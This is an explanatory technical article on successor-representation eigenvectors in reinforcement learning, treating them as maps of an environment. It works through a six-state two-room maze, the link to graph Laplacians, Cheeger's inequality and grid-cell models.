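# Successor representation eigenvectors as maps of an environment

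## States, policies and the successor representation

The successor representation describes each state of an environment by the states that tend to follow it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a framework for designing agents that learn from experience to maximise a numerical reward (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering Temporal Structure*). The representation is a matrix with one row for every state in which the agent might start and one column for every state it might visit. Each entry is the expected number of future visits to the column's state when the agent starts in the row's state, with later visits counting for less. Dayan (1993) introduced the representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, arguing that a learner should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them.

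Much of the later interest in this matrix is in its eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns one number to every state, so a maze's floor plan can be coloured by those numbers. The colours often change at the doorways and divide the maze into rooms, which makes the picture look like a map of the environment. Whether it is one depends partly on the mathematics of matrices, partly on the maze, and partly on the agent's policy, which is used to compute the matrix.

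### States, actions and values

At each time step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and receives a reward, which is a number. The probabilities p are the dynamics of the environment. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive. A reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy π.

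To predict where the agent will go, one needs the policy and the dynamics together. They combine into a single policy-induced transition matrix P:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

Each row of P lists the probabilities of moving from one state to every state in a single step, so it sums to 1. Because P sums over actions, it doesn't distinguish randomness in the agent's choices from randomness in the environment. An entry of 1/3 might come from an agent that chooses at random among three reliable actions, or from an agent that always takes the same action in an environment where that action has three equally likely outcomes.

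A very small environment is enough to make all of this concrete. It has six states in two rooms, with states 1, 2 and 3 in the left room and states 4, 5 and 6 in the right. Within a room the agent can step from any state to any other. The only way between the rooms is a door that joins states 3 and 4. Every state offers three actions, and the agent picks among them at random with equal chances. In states 3 and 4 the three actions lead to the two other states of the room and through the door. States 1, 2, 5 and 6 have only two neighbours, so there the third action leaves the agent where it is. The transition matrix is then:

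| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

### Counting future visits

P covers one step. Multiplying P by itself gives the chances for two steps, and P to the power t gives the chances for t steps. The successor representation (SR), written M here, adds up all of these with the discount applied:

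M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

The identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, accounts for the agent's current visit. M(s, s′) is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s and follows π.

The infinite sum has a short closed form. Multiplying every term by γP shifts the series along by one place, so γPM equals M − I. Rearranging gives (I − γP)M = I, and hence

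M = (I − γP)⁻¹

The series converges because γ is below 1. For the six-state example with γ = 0.9, the inverse comes out as follows, to two decimals:

| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.21 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 3.21 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 2.59 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
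| 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 1.94 | 3.21 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 1.94 | 2.21 | 3.21 |

Every row sums to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), the total discounted time available, but the rows differ in how the agent divides that time among states. From state 3, beside the door, the agent moves to state 1 or state 4 with probability 1/3 each, yet M gives 1.94 visits to state 1 and only 1.41 to state 4. This is because an agent that steps to state 1 tends to return there, whereas one that steps through the door usually moves further into the other room. M therefore begins to separate the two rooms, although P doesn't label which room each state belongs to.

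The same effect makes the SR sensitive to walls. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example similar to one of Dayan's. Point A is nearer to point C than to point B in a straight line, but a wall separates A from C, so an agent at A can reach B much sooner than C. A is therefore closer to B than to C in the SR.

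The successor representation depends on the policy as well as the walls. Suppose the agent in the six-state example stops wandering, goes straight to state 6 through states 3 and 4, and stays there. Starting from state 1, its discounted visits are 1 to state 1, 0.9 to state 3, 0.81 to state 4 and 7.29 to state 6. State 2 gets none, although it is adjacent to state 1 and the walls have not moved. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reproduces a similar comparison for a small maze. Under a random policy, the entry from one cell to its neighbour is 5.97 and the entry from that cell to a distant one is 0.16. Under the optimal policy, whose path to the goal runs through both, the figures are 1.0 and 0.66.

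Murphy's figures use a slightly different convention, which starts counting at the next state rather than the present one. His matrix equals (M − I)/γ. Subtracting the identity and dividing by a constant changes the entries but not the eigenvectors, so the pictures are the same under either convention.

### From visits to values

The original use of all this counting was to compute values. If r lists the expected immediate reward in each state, then the value of a state is the number of discounted visits to each state multiplied by the reward found there:

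v(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′), summed over all s′, or in matrix form v = Mr

If state 6 has a reward of 1 and the other states have none, the values are the last column of the table, rising from 0.79 in states 1 and 2 to 1.06 in state 3, 1.94 in state 4, 2.21 in state 5 and 3.21 in state 6. An agent in state 3 can compare its neighbours' values and see that it should go through the door. If the reward moves to state 2, the values are the second column, and the agent doesn't need to relearn anything about the environment.

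This puts the SR between two kinds of method, as Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman explain in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*. Methods that learn values directly need little computation to use but adapt slowly when rewards change far away. Methods that learn a full model of the environment and plan with it are flexible but need a lot of computation. Recent work still uses the SR's separation of rewards from predictions of future states. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) computed values for a random walk in a gridworld of 84 free cells and had their agent act greedily on them. When the goal moved, the agent only had to re-estimate the reward, and it kept nearly its maximum return across every change. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent with no successor structure lost most of its return each time.

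Mr gives the values under the policy used to compute M, but an agent that acts greedily on those values no longer follows that policy. Côté-Gauthier and her co-authors accept this mismatch and always use the random walk to calculate the values. This is enough for reaching a single goal, but it does not give the optimal policy in general.

### Learning the matrix from experience

So far the calculation has started from P, which an agent dropped into an unfamiliar maze does not have. Dayan showed that it can do without. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating values, works by nudging each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The same method learns the SR once visits take the place of rewards. After a move from s to s′, the agent updates its estimate M̂ for every state j:

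M̂(s, j) ← M̂(s, j) + η [ 1{s = j} + γM̂(s′, j) − M̂(s, j) ]

Here 1{s = j} is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size that controls how far one observation shifts the estimate. The term in brackets is a prediction error, the visits the agent now has reason to expect minus the visits it expected before.

Two steps are enough to show how information spreads between states. Suppose the table starts at zero, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1 (the default step size used by Stachenfeld and her co-authors), and the agent walks from state 3 to state 4 and back. The move out of state 3 raises M̂(3, 3) to 0.1. The move back raises M̂(4, 4) to 0.1 and M̂(4, 3) to 0.009, because state 4 has just led to a state from which the agent expects to visit state 3. The values 0.1 and 0.009 are tiny fractions of the true entries, 2.59 and 1.41, but the estimates converge on (I − γP)⁻¹ in the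 limit, given suitable step sizes and enough visits to every state. Here P is induced by the policy that generated the moves, so an agent that never goes through the door will learn a matrix for two sealed rooms.

### Eigenvectors as pictures

Any list of six numbers, one per state, can be treated as a pattern over the two rooms. Multiplying the pattern by P replaces the number at each state with the average of the numbers at the states the agent might go to next. This changes the shape of most patterns. For example, if a pattern is +1 throughout the left room and −1 throughout the right, one multiplication leaves states 1 and 2 at +1 and states 5 and 6 at −1, but state 3 drops to +1/3 and state 4 rises to −1/3 because each has a neighbour across the door.

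An eigenvector of the matrix P is a non-zero pattern e that P rescales by a single factor, the eigenvalue λ, so that Pe = λe. The simplest is the constant pattern, which has the same number everywhere. Averaging equal numbers leaves them unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. A pattern that separates the two rooms can also be an eigenvector, but only if its values are already closer to zero at the door.

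The SR has the same eigenvectors as P. If one step multiplies a pattern by λ, then t steps multiply it by λᵗ, and the discounted sum over all steps multiplies it by 1/(1 − γλ). For the constant pattern with γ = 0.9, that factor is 10, the row sum of the table above. When the eigenvalues are real, as in the six-state example, a larger λ gives a larger factor. If λ is near 1, averaging over next states barely changes the pattern, so the pattern varies slowly between neighbouring states. The eigenvectors are usually numbered from the largest SR eigenvalue down, so the first is constant and the second is the smoothest non-constant one.

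An eigenvector can be drawn without further mathematics. *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022) computes the eigenvectors of a learned SR matrix for a square room and reshapes each list of numbers to the shape of the room. A colour scale from blue for low numbers to red for high ones makes each picture a heat map. The first 30 pictures show grid-like patterns that become finer as the eigenvalue shrinks.

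Two features of these heat maps are easy to misread. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, as Machado, Barreto and their co-authors point out, so swapping red and blue doesn't change the meaning. The eigenvector is also a list of numbers, with no walls or coordinates. Whoever draws the heat map adds the layout, and if they plotted the same numbers on a shuffled floor plan, the rooms would no longer be visible.

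### The claim under test

Stachenfeld and her co-authors drew such pictures for an enclosure of several rooms. The second eigenvector looked almost entirely blue in the left half and almost entirely red in the right, with a smooth but steep change at the doorway. The researchers connected their work to the psychologist Edward Tolman's idea of a cognitive map, a geometric representation of the environment that can guide navigation. They suggested that divisions like the one at the doorway could supply subgoals for an agent. If this interpretation is right, a person could also recognise the environment from what an agent has learned.

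The claim that the picture is a map of the environment bundles together four premises, which can fail separately:

1. The eigenvectors of the SR agree with those of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states connect to which. Mathematicians know a good deal about how Laplacian eigenvectors follow the shape of a graph, and this premise carries that knowledge over to the SR. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, state the equivalence for a uniform random policy.

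2. The smooth eigenvectors show rooms and bottlenecks, a bottleneck being a state or transition through which nearly all traffic between two well-connected regions must pass. A slowly varying pattern need not change at a doorway just because a doorway is there.

3. The eigenvectors describe the environment and not the policy. The SR depends on both, and the agent that walked straight to state 6 has already shown how far its entries can move while the walls stay put.

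4. Neural networks recover the eigenvectors. A table with one row per state is out of the question when the agent sees the raw pixels of a video game, so a network has to estimate the eigenvectors, or the SR from which they come, and the picture is then only as good as the estimate.

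## When the successor representation and the graph Laplacian share eigenvectors

The graph Laplacian starts from a barer description of an environment than the SR does. Draw a dot for every state and a line between two states if the agent can step from one to the other, and the result is a graph. Its adjacency matrix A has a 1 for every pair of states with a line between them and a 0 for every other pair. A state's degree is the number of lines that end there. The degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the combinatorial Laplacian is the difference between the two matrices:

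L = D − A

Multiplying a pattern f by L replaces the number at each state with the sum of its differences from its neighbours' numbers. State 3 of the six-state maze has neighbours 1, 2 and 4, so its new number is 3f(3) − f(1) − f(2) − f(4). A constant pattern becomes zero everywhere, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. For any eigenvector of length 1, the eigenvalue is the sum of the squared differences along all the lines of the graph. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore change little from one state to the next.

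The lines can also have weights, for instance to show that the agent uses some of them more often than others. A symmetric weight matrix W then takes the place of A, and D contains the row sums of W. The normalised Laplacian adjusts for the fact that some states have more connections than others:

N = D^(−1/2) (D − W) D^(−1/2)

Here D^(1/2) is the diagonal matrix of the square roots of the degrees, and D^(−1/2) is its inverse.

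### Proto-value functions

Mahadevan (2005), in *Proto-Value Functions*, proposed using these eigenvectors in reinforcement learning. He wanted a small set of patterns that an agent could add together to approximate any value function in its environment. He used the eigenvectors of the state graph's Laplacian, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and called them proto-value functions. An agent can compute them before it has seen any reward. In a three-room gridworld with 1,260 states, ten of them approximated the optimal value function reasonably well, and twenty did so fairly accurately.

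Like the SR, these patterns are sensitive to walls, because a Laplacian eigenvector varies smoothly along the routes the agent can walk. Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, added the practical argument that a crude undirected graph of which states are near each other can be much easier to estimate than the true transition probabilities under a policy.

The link between the graph Laplacian and the SR needs a proof because the SR is computed from P, which contains every transition probability, while a plain graph leaves most of them out.

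### The proof

Machado and colleagues write out a proof of the theorem and credit Stachenfeld and colleagues as the first to state the equivalence explicitly. The theorem assumes that γ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that the agent walks at random on an undirected graph, so the transition matrix is P = D⁻¹W for some symmetric W.

The SR has the same eigenvectors as P, and an eigenvalue λ of P corresponds to the eigenvalue μ = 1/(1 − γλ) of the SR. Solving for λ gives, for any shared eigenvector e:

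Pe = [(1 − μ⁻¹)/γ] e

Subtracting this from e gives the Laplacian eigenvalue, ν:

(I − P)e = νe, where ν = 1 − (1 − μ⁻¹)/γ

Now the graph comes in. Replace P with D⁻¹W and multiply both sides by D^(1/2). The left side becomes D^(−1/2)(D − W)e, which is the same as N multiplied by D^(1/2)e. Hence

N (D^(1/2)e) = ν (D^(1/2)e)

So D^(1/2)e is an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian. Multiplying the SR eigenvector's value at each state by the square root of that state's degree gives the Laplacian eigenvector. Machado and colleagues include an extra factor of 1/γ in their proof, but it scales every value equally and doesn't change the pattern.

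Only the last step assumes the graph is symmetric. The earlier steps hold for any transition matrix, so the equivalence can fail in an environment only if no symmetric W produces that environment's P.

The formula for ν also reverses the order of the eigenvectors, since ν falls as μ rises. The smoothest patterns have the smallest Laplacian eigenvalues and the largest SR eigenvalues. In describing their picture of the divided enclosure, Stachenfeld and colleagues mistakenly write "second-smallest" instead of "second-largest" for the SR eigenvalue. The reversal also helps in practice because, as Machado and colleagues point out, estimates of the largest eigenvalues are more robust to noise.

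### Eigenvectors of the six-state maze

In the six-state maze, every row of W sums to 3 if W counts the moves that leave the agent where it is. D^(1/2) then multiplies every state by the same number, and the SR and the normalised Laplacian have identical eigenvectors:

| Laplacian eigenvalue ν | Eigenvector | SR eigenvalue, γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
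| 0.146 | (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1) | 1.74 | 4.32 | 6.46 |
| 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1, −2, −2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.521 | (0.28, 0.28, −1, 1, −0.28, −0.28) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

We can check the second line against the SR matrix for γ = 0.9. Multiplying the row for state 3 by the second eigenvector gives 2.42, which is 4.32 times the eigenvector's entry for that state, 0.56.

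The discount factor changes the last three columns and nothing else. A far-sighted agent and a short-sighted one that follow the same policy have different SRs but the same pictures. (The limit is γ = 0. The SR is then the identity matrix, every pattern is an eigenvector, and the pictures contain no information.)

The discount factor does affect how much each eigenvector contributes to a value function. Under the random policy, the value function v = Mr is the sum of the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its SR eigenvalue and by its overlap with the reward. In the earlier example, with a reward of 1 in state 6 and γ = 0.9, the first two eigenvectors alone give values of 0.73, 0.73, 1.14, 2.19, 2.60 and 2.60. The true values are 0.79, 0.79, 1.06, 1.94, 2.21 and 3.21. The two eigenvectors are enough to direct an agent through the door, but not to distinguish state 6 from state 5. This helps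 explain why ten proto-value functions worked so well in Mahadevan's 1,260 states.

Three of the eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 1, so any combination of them is also an eigenvector. A program may therefore return (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), or a mixture of all three that resembles none of the patterns in the table, and two correct programs can draw different pictures of the same maze. The theorem guarantees that the SR and the Laplacian share this whole family of eigenvectors, but not that software will return the same ones.

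### Walls and sticking doors

Machado and colleagues note that scaling by D^(1/2) is harmless when every state has the same number of actions, which is often the case. But this depends on how the graph is built. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, and the SR counts that as another visit to the same state. The graph equivalent is a self-loop, a line from a state to itself. A plain adjacency graph has no self-loops, so the degrees in the six-state maze are 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2, even though every state offers three actions.

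Omitting the self-loops doesn't change the combinatorial Laplacian, L = D − W, because a self-loop adds the same amount to D and to W. In the six-state maze, L is therefore 3(I − P), which has the same eigenvectors as the SR. The same is true in an ordinary gridworld with four reliable actions and a uniform random policy, where L = 4(I − P).

The normalised Laplacian of the plain graph has different eigenvectors. The first is proportional to (1, 1, 1.22, 1.22, 1, 1) rather than constant, and the second is (1, 1, 0.72, −0.72, −1, −1). Undoing the degree scaling turns the 0.72 into 0.59, which still differs from the SR's 0.56. These values are for a different agent, one that chooses only among moves that succeed. The signs still separate the rooms, so using the wrong Laplacian would be hard to spot by eye.

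So the first premise holds exactly in the gridworlds researchers most often draw, provided they pair the SR with the right Laplacian. It is safer to choose the Laplacian by its formula than by its name, because Machado and colleagues call N the "combinatorial graph Laplacian" in one place and the normalised Laplacian in another.

A plain graph also omits probabilities. Suppose the door in the six-state maze sticks, so that the agent gets through on only one attempt in ten and otherwise stays in place. The adjacency matrix and its eigenvectors don't change, but the second eigenvector of the SR becomes (1, 1, 0.94, −0.94, −1, −1), which is much closer to two flat blocks. The eigenvectors agree again if the door has a weight of 0.1 in W and states 3 and 4 have self-loops of 0.9. An agent that learns the SR from experience gets these weights without constructing a graph. Machado and colleagues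 count this among the SR's advantages over earlier methods, which added each observed transition once, however often it occurred.

### One-way moves

If the agent can't go back the way it came, the theorem doesn't hold for any choice of weights. For example, suppose an agent on a ring of three states can move only from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. Multiplying a pattern by P then replaces each state's number with the number at the next state. The pattern (1, −1/2, −1/2) becomes (−1/2, −1/2, 1), which is the original shifted one place round the ring and is not a real multiple of it.

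The constant pattern is still an eigenvector, but the other two are complex. They are (1, ω, ω²) and (1, ω², ω), where ω = −1/2 + (√3/2)i is a cube root of 1. With γ = 0.9, their SR eigenvalues are 0.54 + 0.29i and 0.54 − 0.29i. A heat map with a single colour scale can't display these complex values. The two eigenvalues also have the same absolute value, so ranking by absolute value doesn't determine which eigenvector comes second.

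The usual remedy is to symmetrise P, here by averaging it with its transpose. The agent in the resulting model steps either way round the ring with probability 1/2. The Laplacian eigenvalues are then 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and every real pattern whose three numbers sum to zero is an eigenvector. The eigenvectors are real again, but a ring that runs in the opposite direction gives the same matrix, and so does a ring where the agent picks its direction at random. Nobody could tell from the eigenvectors which of the three environments they came from. This is a serious loss in a map, because planning a route through a one-way environment requires knowing the direction of travel.

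One-way moves don't always make the eigenvectors complex. Suppose the door in the six-state maze lets the agent pass from left to right but not back, and an attempt to return leaves it in state 4. The second eigenvector of the SR is then (1, 1, 0.73, 0, 0, 0), with eigenvalue 5.54 for γ = 0.9. This eigenvector is real, and it reflects the door's direction because its entries are zero in the room that the agent can't leave. A graph that represents the door as an undirected edge gives the earlier pattern with two mirrored halves.

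Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that work on these representations usually assumes a symmetric P, which excludes most cases of practical interest. They give deterministic environments with uniform policies as an example where the assumption holds. Those conditions are not quite sufficient, because the agent must also be able to undo its moves. The three-state ring is deterministic and its only possible policy is therefore uniform, but its P is not symmetric.

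### Alternatives for asymmetric matrices

In a footnote, Machado and colleagues specify that they use the right eigenvectors of an asymmetric SR, which satisfy Me = μe. The left eigenvectors, which satisfy eᵀM = μeᵀ, can look entirely different. With the one-way door, the first right eigenvector is constant, while the first left eigenvector is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which is proportional to the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The right eigenvectors keep the meaning described in the first section, but they can still have complex entries.

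Any real matrix M has a singular value decomposition M = FΣBᵀ with real singular vectors. These vectors are the columns of F and B, which have length 1 and are perpendicular within each matrix, and the diagonal of Σ contains the non-negative singular values. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) uses the columns of F with the largest singular values to represent states, and allows any transition matrix. If P is symmetric, these columns are eigenvectors of the SR, and the singular values equal its eigenvalues and lie between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ).

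Without symmetry, the SR's eigendecomposition and singular value decomposition can differ greatly, even when every move is two-way. Le Lan and colleagues give the example of a star with 400 states, where 399 outer states connect only to a central hub. With γ = 0.99, no eigenvalue of the SR can exceed 100, but the largest singular value is 996 because every outer state leads directly to the hub. A reward of 1 at the hub gives each outer state a value of about 50, so the vector of these 399 values has a Euclidean length of about 1,000. A pattern therefore ranks high in the singular value decomposition if a small reward vector can produce large values across many states. This is a reasonable criterion for approximating value functions, but a pattern that meets it need not vary slowly from state to state.

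Giorgi and colleagues keep the Laplacian and symmetrise it with more care. Let Φ be the diagonal matrix of the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state. Their Laplacian is

L = I − (P + Φ⁻¹PᵀΦ)/2

The second matrix in the brackets describes the walk in reverse. Its entry for s and s′ is the probability that an agent now in s was in s′ one step earlier, after it has been walking for a long time. On an undirected graph, forward and backward steps have the same probabilities, so the formula reduces to I − P, which has the same eigenvectors as the SR even when degrees differ. On the three-state ring, the formula averages the two directions, with the loss already described.

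The formula doesn't work for the one-way door. The agent ends up permanently in the right room, so the left room's share of time is zero and Φ has no inverse. Giorgi and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent can get from every state to every other. Random restarts would make every share positive, but they would also add jumps to P that are unrelated to the doors or walls.

The graph theorist Fan Chung published an earlier version of this matrix in 2005, as a Laplacian for directed graphs. Mahadevan and Maggioni cite it as a way to extend proto-value functions to one-way moves. Its eigenvectors are those of Giorgi and colleagues' matrix with each state's entry multiplied by the square root of that state's stationary probability, much as D^(1/2) links the SR to the normalised Laplacian. In 2019, Wu, Tucker and Nachum gave a more general definition that also covers continuous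 state spaces. They wrote it for a space of functions where every sum over states is weighted by the stationary probabilities.

Giorgi and colleagues argue that this definition is easy to misread, because someone who takes its symbols for ordinary matrices will leave out the weights. They find two published examples. Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2024) give I − (P + Pᵀ)/2 as the general formula, and Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) give I − (PΦ⁻¹ + Φ⁻¹Pᵀ)/2. Both have the same eigenvectors as the correct matrix if the agent spends equal time in every state, but otherwise they may not. In the six-state maze, for example, the agent that never bumps into walls spends 1.5 times as long in state 3 as in state 1. The rows of (P + Pᵀ)/2 should all sum to 1, but they sum to 11/12 for state 1 and 7/6 for state 3. The constant pattern is therefore no longer an eigenvector, and the formula doesn't give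 a Laplacian.

Giorgi and colleagues think that neither slip affected the papers' results. Gomez and his co-authors mostly study environments where the stationary distribution is uniform, and they print a correct general formula in their appendix. The learning algorithms in this line of work average over transitions the agent has experienced instead of evaluating these formulas directly. The agent experiences more transitions from states where it spends more time, so the average includes the missing weights.

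## How eigenvectors show rooms and bottlenecks

The graph Laplacian's eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues often show where rooms and doors are, even though its definition refers to neither. A pattern that isn't constant has to change somewhere, and a change adds least to the eigenvalue where few transitions cross it, as at a door.

### The cheapest place to change

To make the cost precise, take a graph where every state has the same degree d. The six-state maze with its self-loops is one, with d = 3. Each pattern f gets a score:

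score(f) = Σ (f(s) − f(s′))² / (d Σ f(s)²)

The top sum is over the lines of the graph, and the bottom sum is over its states. The division stops a pattern from getting a low score merely because its numbers are small. The constant pattern scores 0. The second eigenvector has the lowest score of all patterns orthogonal to the constant one, which here means patterns whose entries sum to zero. *Cheeger's Inequality*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, shows that this score is the eigenvector's eigenvalue. Graph theorists write this eigenvalue as λ₂. It is the second value of ν in the earlier table, not an eigenvalue of P. Each later eigenvector has the lowest score among patterns orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

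If the entries sum to zero, some states have positive entries and others have negative ones, so the values must drop somewhere along every route from the positive group to the negative group. A drop inside a well-connected room adds to the score on many lines at once, while a drop at a door adds to it on only one.

On the six-state maze, a pattern that separates state 1 from the other five states scores 0.8. A pattern that is +1 throughout the left room and −1 throughout the right scores 0.222. The second eigenvector, (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), scores 0.146. This is lower than the flat pattern's score because the differences are squared, so a single drop of 2 adds more than several smaller ones. Three equal drops of 0.67 on the way from state 1 to state 5 give a score of 0.175. The best arrangement is a large drop at the door and a small one on either side, because each drop inside a room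 counts on two lines and the drop at the door counts on only one. The door is one of seven lines between different states, and it accounts for 62% of the eigenvector's squared change.

### Cheeger's inequality

Cheeger's inequality turns this reasoning into a theorem. It uses the conductance of a region, which is the number of lines that leave the region divided by the sum of its states' degrees. For an agent that is equally likely to be anywhere in one room of the six-state maze, this is the chance that its next move takes it out of the room. Let h be the lowest conductance of any region that contains at most half of the graph's total degree. Then the second eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian satisfies

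h²/2 ≤ λ₂ ≤ 2h

In the six-state maze, the best region is a single room, which has one line out and a total degree of 9. So h is 1/9, or about 0.111, and the theorem bounds λ₂ between 0.006 and 0.222. The true value is 0.146.

The flat pattern's score equals the upper limit of 0.222 because the proof of that limit uses the same kind of pattern. The proof assigns one value to the region with the lowest conductance and another to the rest of the graph, and shows that the resulting pattern scores at most 2h. The second eigenvector can't score higher than this pattern, so 2h is an upper limit for it too. Giorgi and colleagues print the upper bound as h, without the factor of 2. The six-state maze is a counterexample to their version, because its second eigenvector scores 0.146 and its h is only 0.111.

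The upper bound means that a bottleneck always produces a small λ₂. With the sticking door, whose weight is 0.1, h falls to 0.0111 and λ₂ falls to 0.0213, just under the upper bound of 0.0222. With the door sealed, λ₂ is exactly 0. The University of Washington's *Introduction to Spectral Graph Theory, Cheeger's inequality* constructs the corresponding pattern, which is constant on each side of the door.

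Inferring a door from an eigenvector uses the other direction of the theorem, which is much weaker. It guarantees only a region with conductance of at most √(2λ₂), which is 0.54 for the six-state maze and hardly counts as a bottleneck. The proof also gives a simple procedure for finding a region at least that good. The procedure sorts the states by their entries in the second eigenvector, tries every place to cut the sorted list in two, and keeps the cut with the lowest conductance. In the six-state maze, this finds the door. The procedure is popular because the eigenvector is quick to compute, while finding the best cut exactly is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known.

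### Four rooms

A maze with more rooms needs more eigenvectors to show them. The University of Washington's *Cheeger's Inequality cont., Spectral Clustering* gives a version of the inequality for k regions. Roughly, the k-th eigenvalue is small if and only if the graph contains k separate regions that all have low conductance. Four rooms with narrow doors should therefore produce four small eigenvalues, the first of them 0, followed by a gap. In the six-state maze, the gap comes after the second eigenvalue. The third is 1, so the theorem implies that any three separate regions include one with a conductance of at least 0.5.

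As a rough illustration of how the eigenvectors look, suppose four equal rooms form a ring, with a door between each room and the next, and each room has a single value. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), listed in order around the ring, contrasts two diagonally opposite rooms and leaves the other two near zero. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) does the same for the other diagonal. The least smooth pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), changes sign at every door.

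The eigenvectors that Machado and colleagues plot for their four-room maze fit this sketch. The values of the first two non-constant eigenvectors differ most between diagonally opposite corners, and the next eigenvector varies over shorter distances. The highest and lowest values are in the corners, far from any door. Readers can find the doors by looking for where the colour changes fastest.

Stachenfeld and colleagues found the rooms in their divided enclosure differently, using normalised cuts, a method from image segmentation. They cut the enclosure in two where the second eigenvector changed sharply, then repeated the procedure on each half. The first cut followed the vertical barrier, and the second round recovered all four rooms. The method uses only the second eigenvector, so nobody needs to interpret the third and fourth.

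### Grid cells

The same group also used the eigenvectors to model the brain. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at a particular location. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations in a regular lattice. In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) propose that each place cell represents one state s′ and fires in proportion to M(s, s′), where s is the animal's current state. The cell's firing across the enclosure then matches a column of the SR. In their model, a grid cell corresponds to an eigenvector. Since a few smooth eigenvectors summarise most of the matrix, the brain could use them to remove noise from its predictions and to divide space at several scales.

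Much of the evidence in the group's earlier paper is visual. The finer eigenvectors of an empty room look lattice-like, and those of a divided enclosure often break at the barriers. The result for a hairpin maze, where walls turn a square enclosure into one long track that doubles back on itself, is more specific. The smooth eigenvectors are simple waves along the track, folded to fit the square. The finer ones repeat in some hallways and not in others, much like the grid cells that Derdikman and Moser had recorded in rats.

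Eigenvectors match grid cells less closely in an empty square than in the hairpin maze. Grid cells fire in a lattice of equilateral triangles, whereas the simplest eigenvectors of a square are products of a horizontal and a vertical wave, which peak on a rectangular lattice. Eigenvectors also have negative entries, but cells cannot fire at a negative rate. de Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, object that dividing a continuous space into states is a subjective choice. They start from cells that respond to walls at a given distance and direction, learn successor predictions for those cells, and obtain grid cells as a low-dimensional summary of the predictions. They report a good fit to recordings from enclosures that experimenters had stretched or divided with barriers.

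### A corridor without a door

None of this shows that a picture in two colours must have a door between them. Take a corridor of ten states where the agent steps left or right at random and stays put if it bumps into an end. The corridor has no rooms and no door. Its second eigenvector is half a wave, positive in one half and negative in the other:

(1, 0.90, 0.72, 0.46, 0.16, −0.16, −0.46, −0.72, −0.90, −1)

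Its λ₂ is about 0.049, a third of the value for the maze with a door. So neither a sign change nor a small eigenvalue proves that there is a bottleneck. Every pattern orthogonal to the constant one changes sign, in any environment. Length alone also makes λ₂ small, since a corridor of 100 states has a λ₂ of about 0.0005.

Conductance does not help here either. Cutting the ten-state corridor in the middle gives a conductance of 0.1, slightly lower than the door's 0.111. This is correct in a sense, because all traffic between the two halves passes through the middle, but nearly the same is true of the next transition along, and neither half is well connected. A door is a bottleneck because it contrasts with the well-connected rooms on either side, and h measures only the cut.

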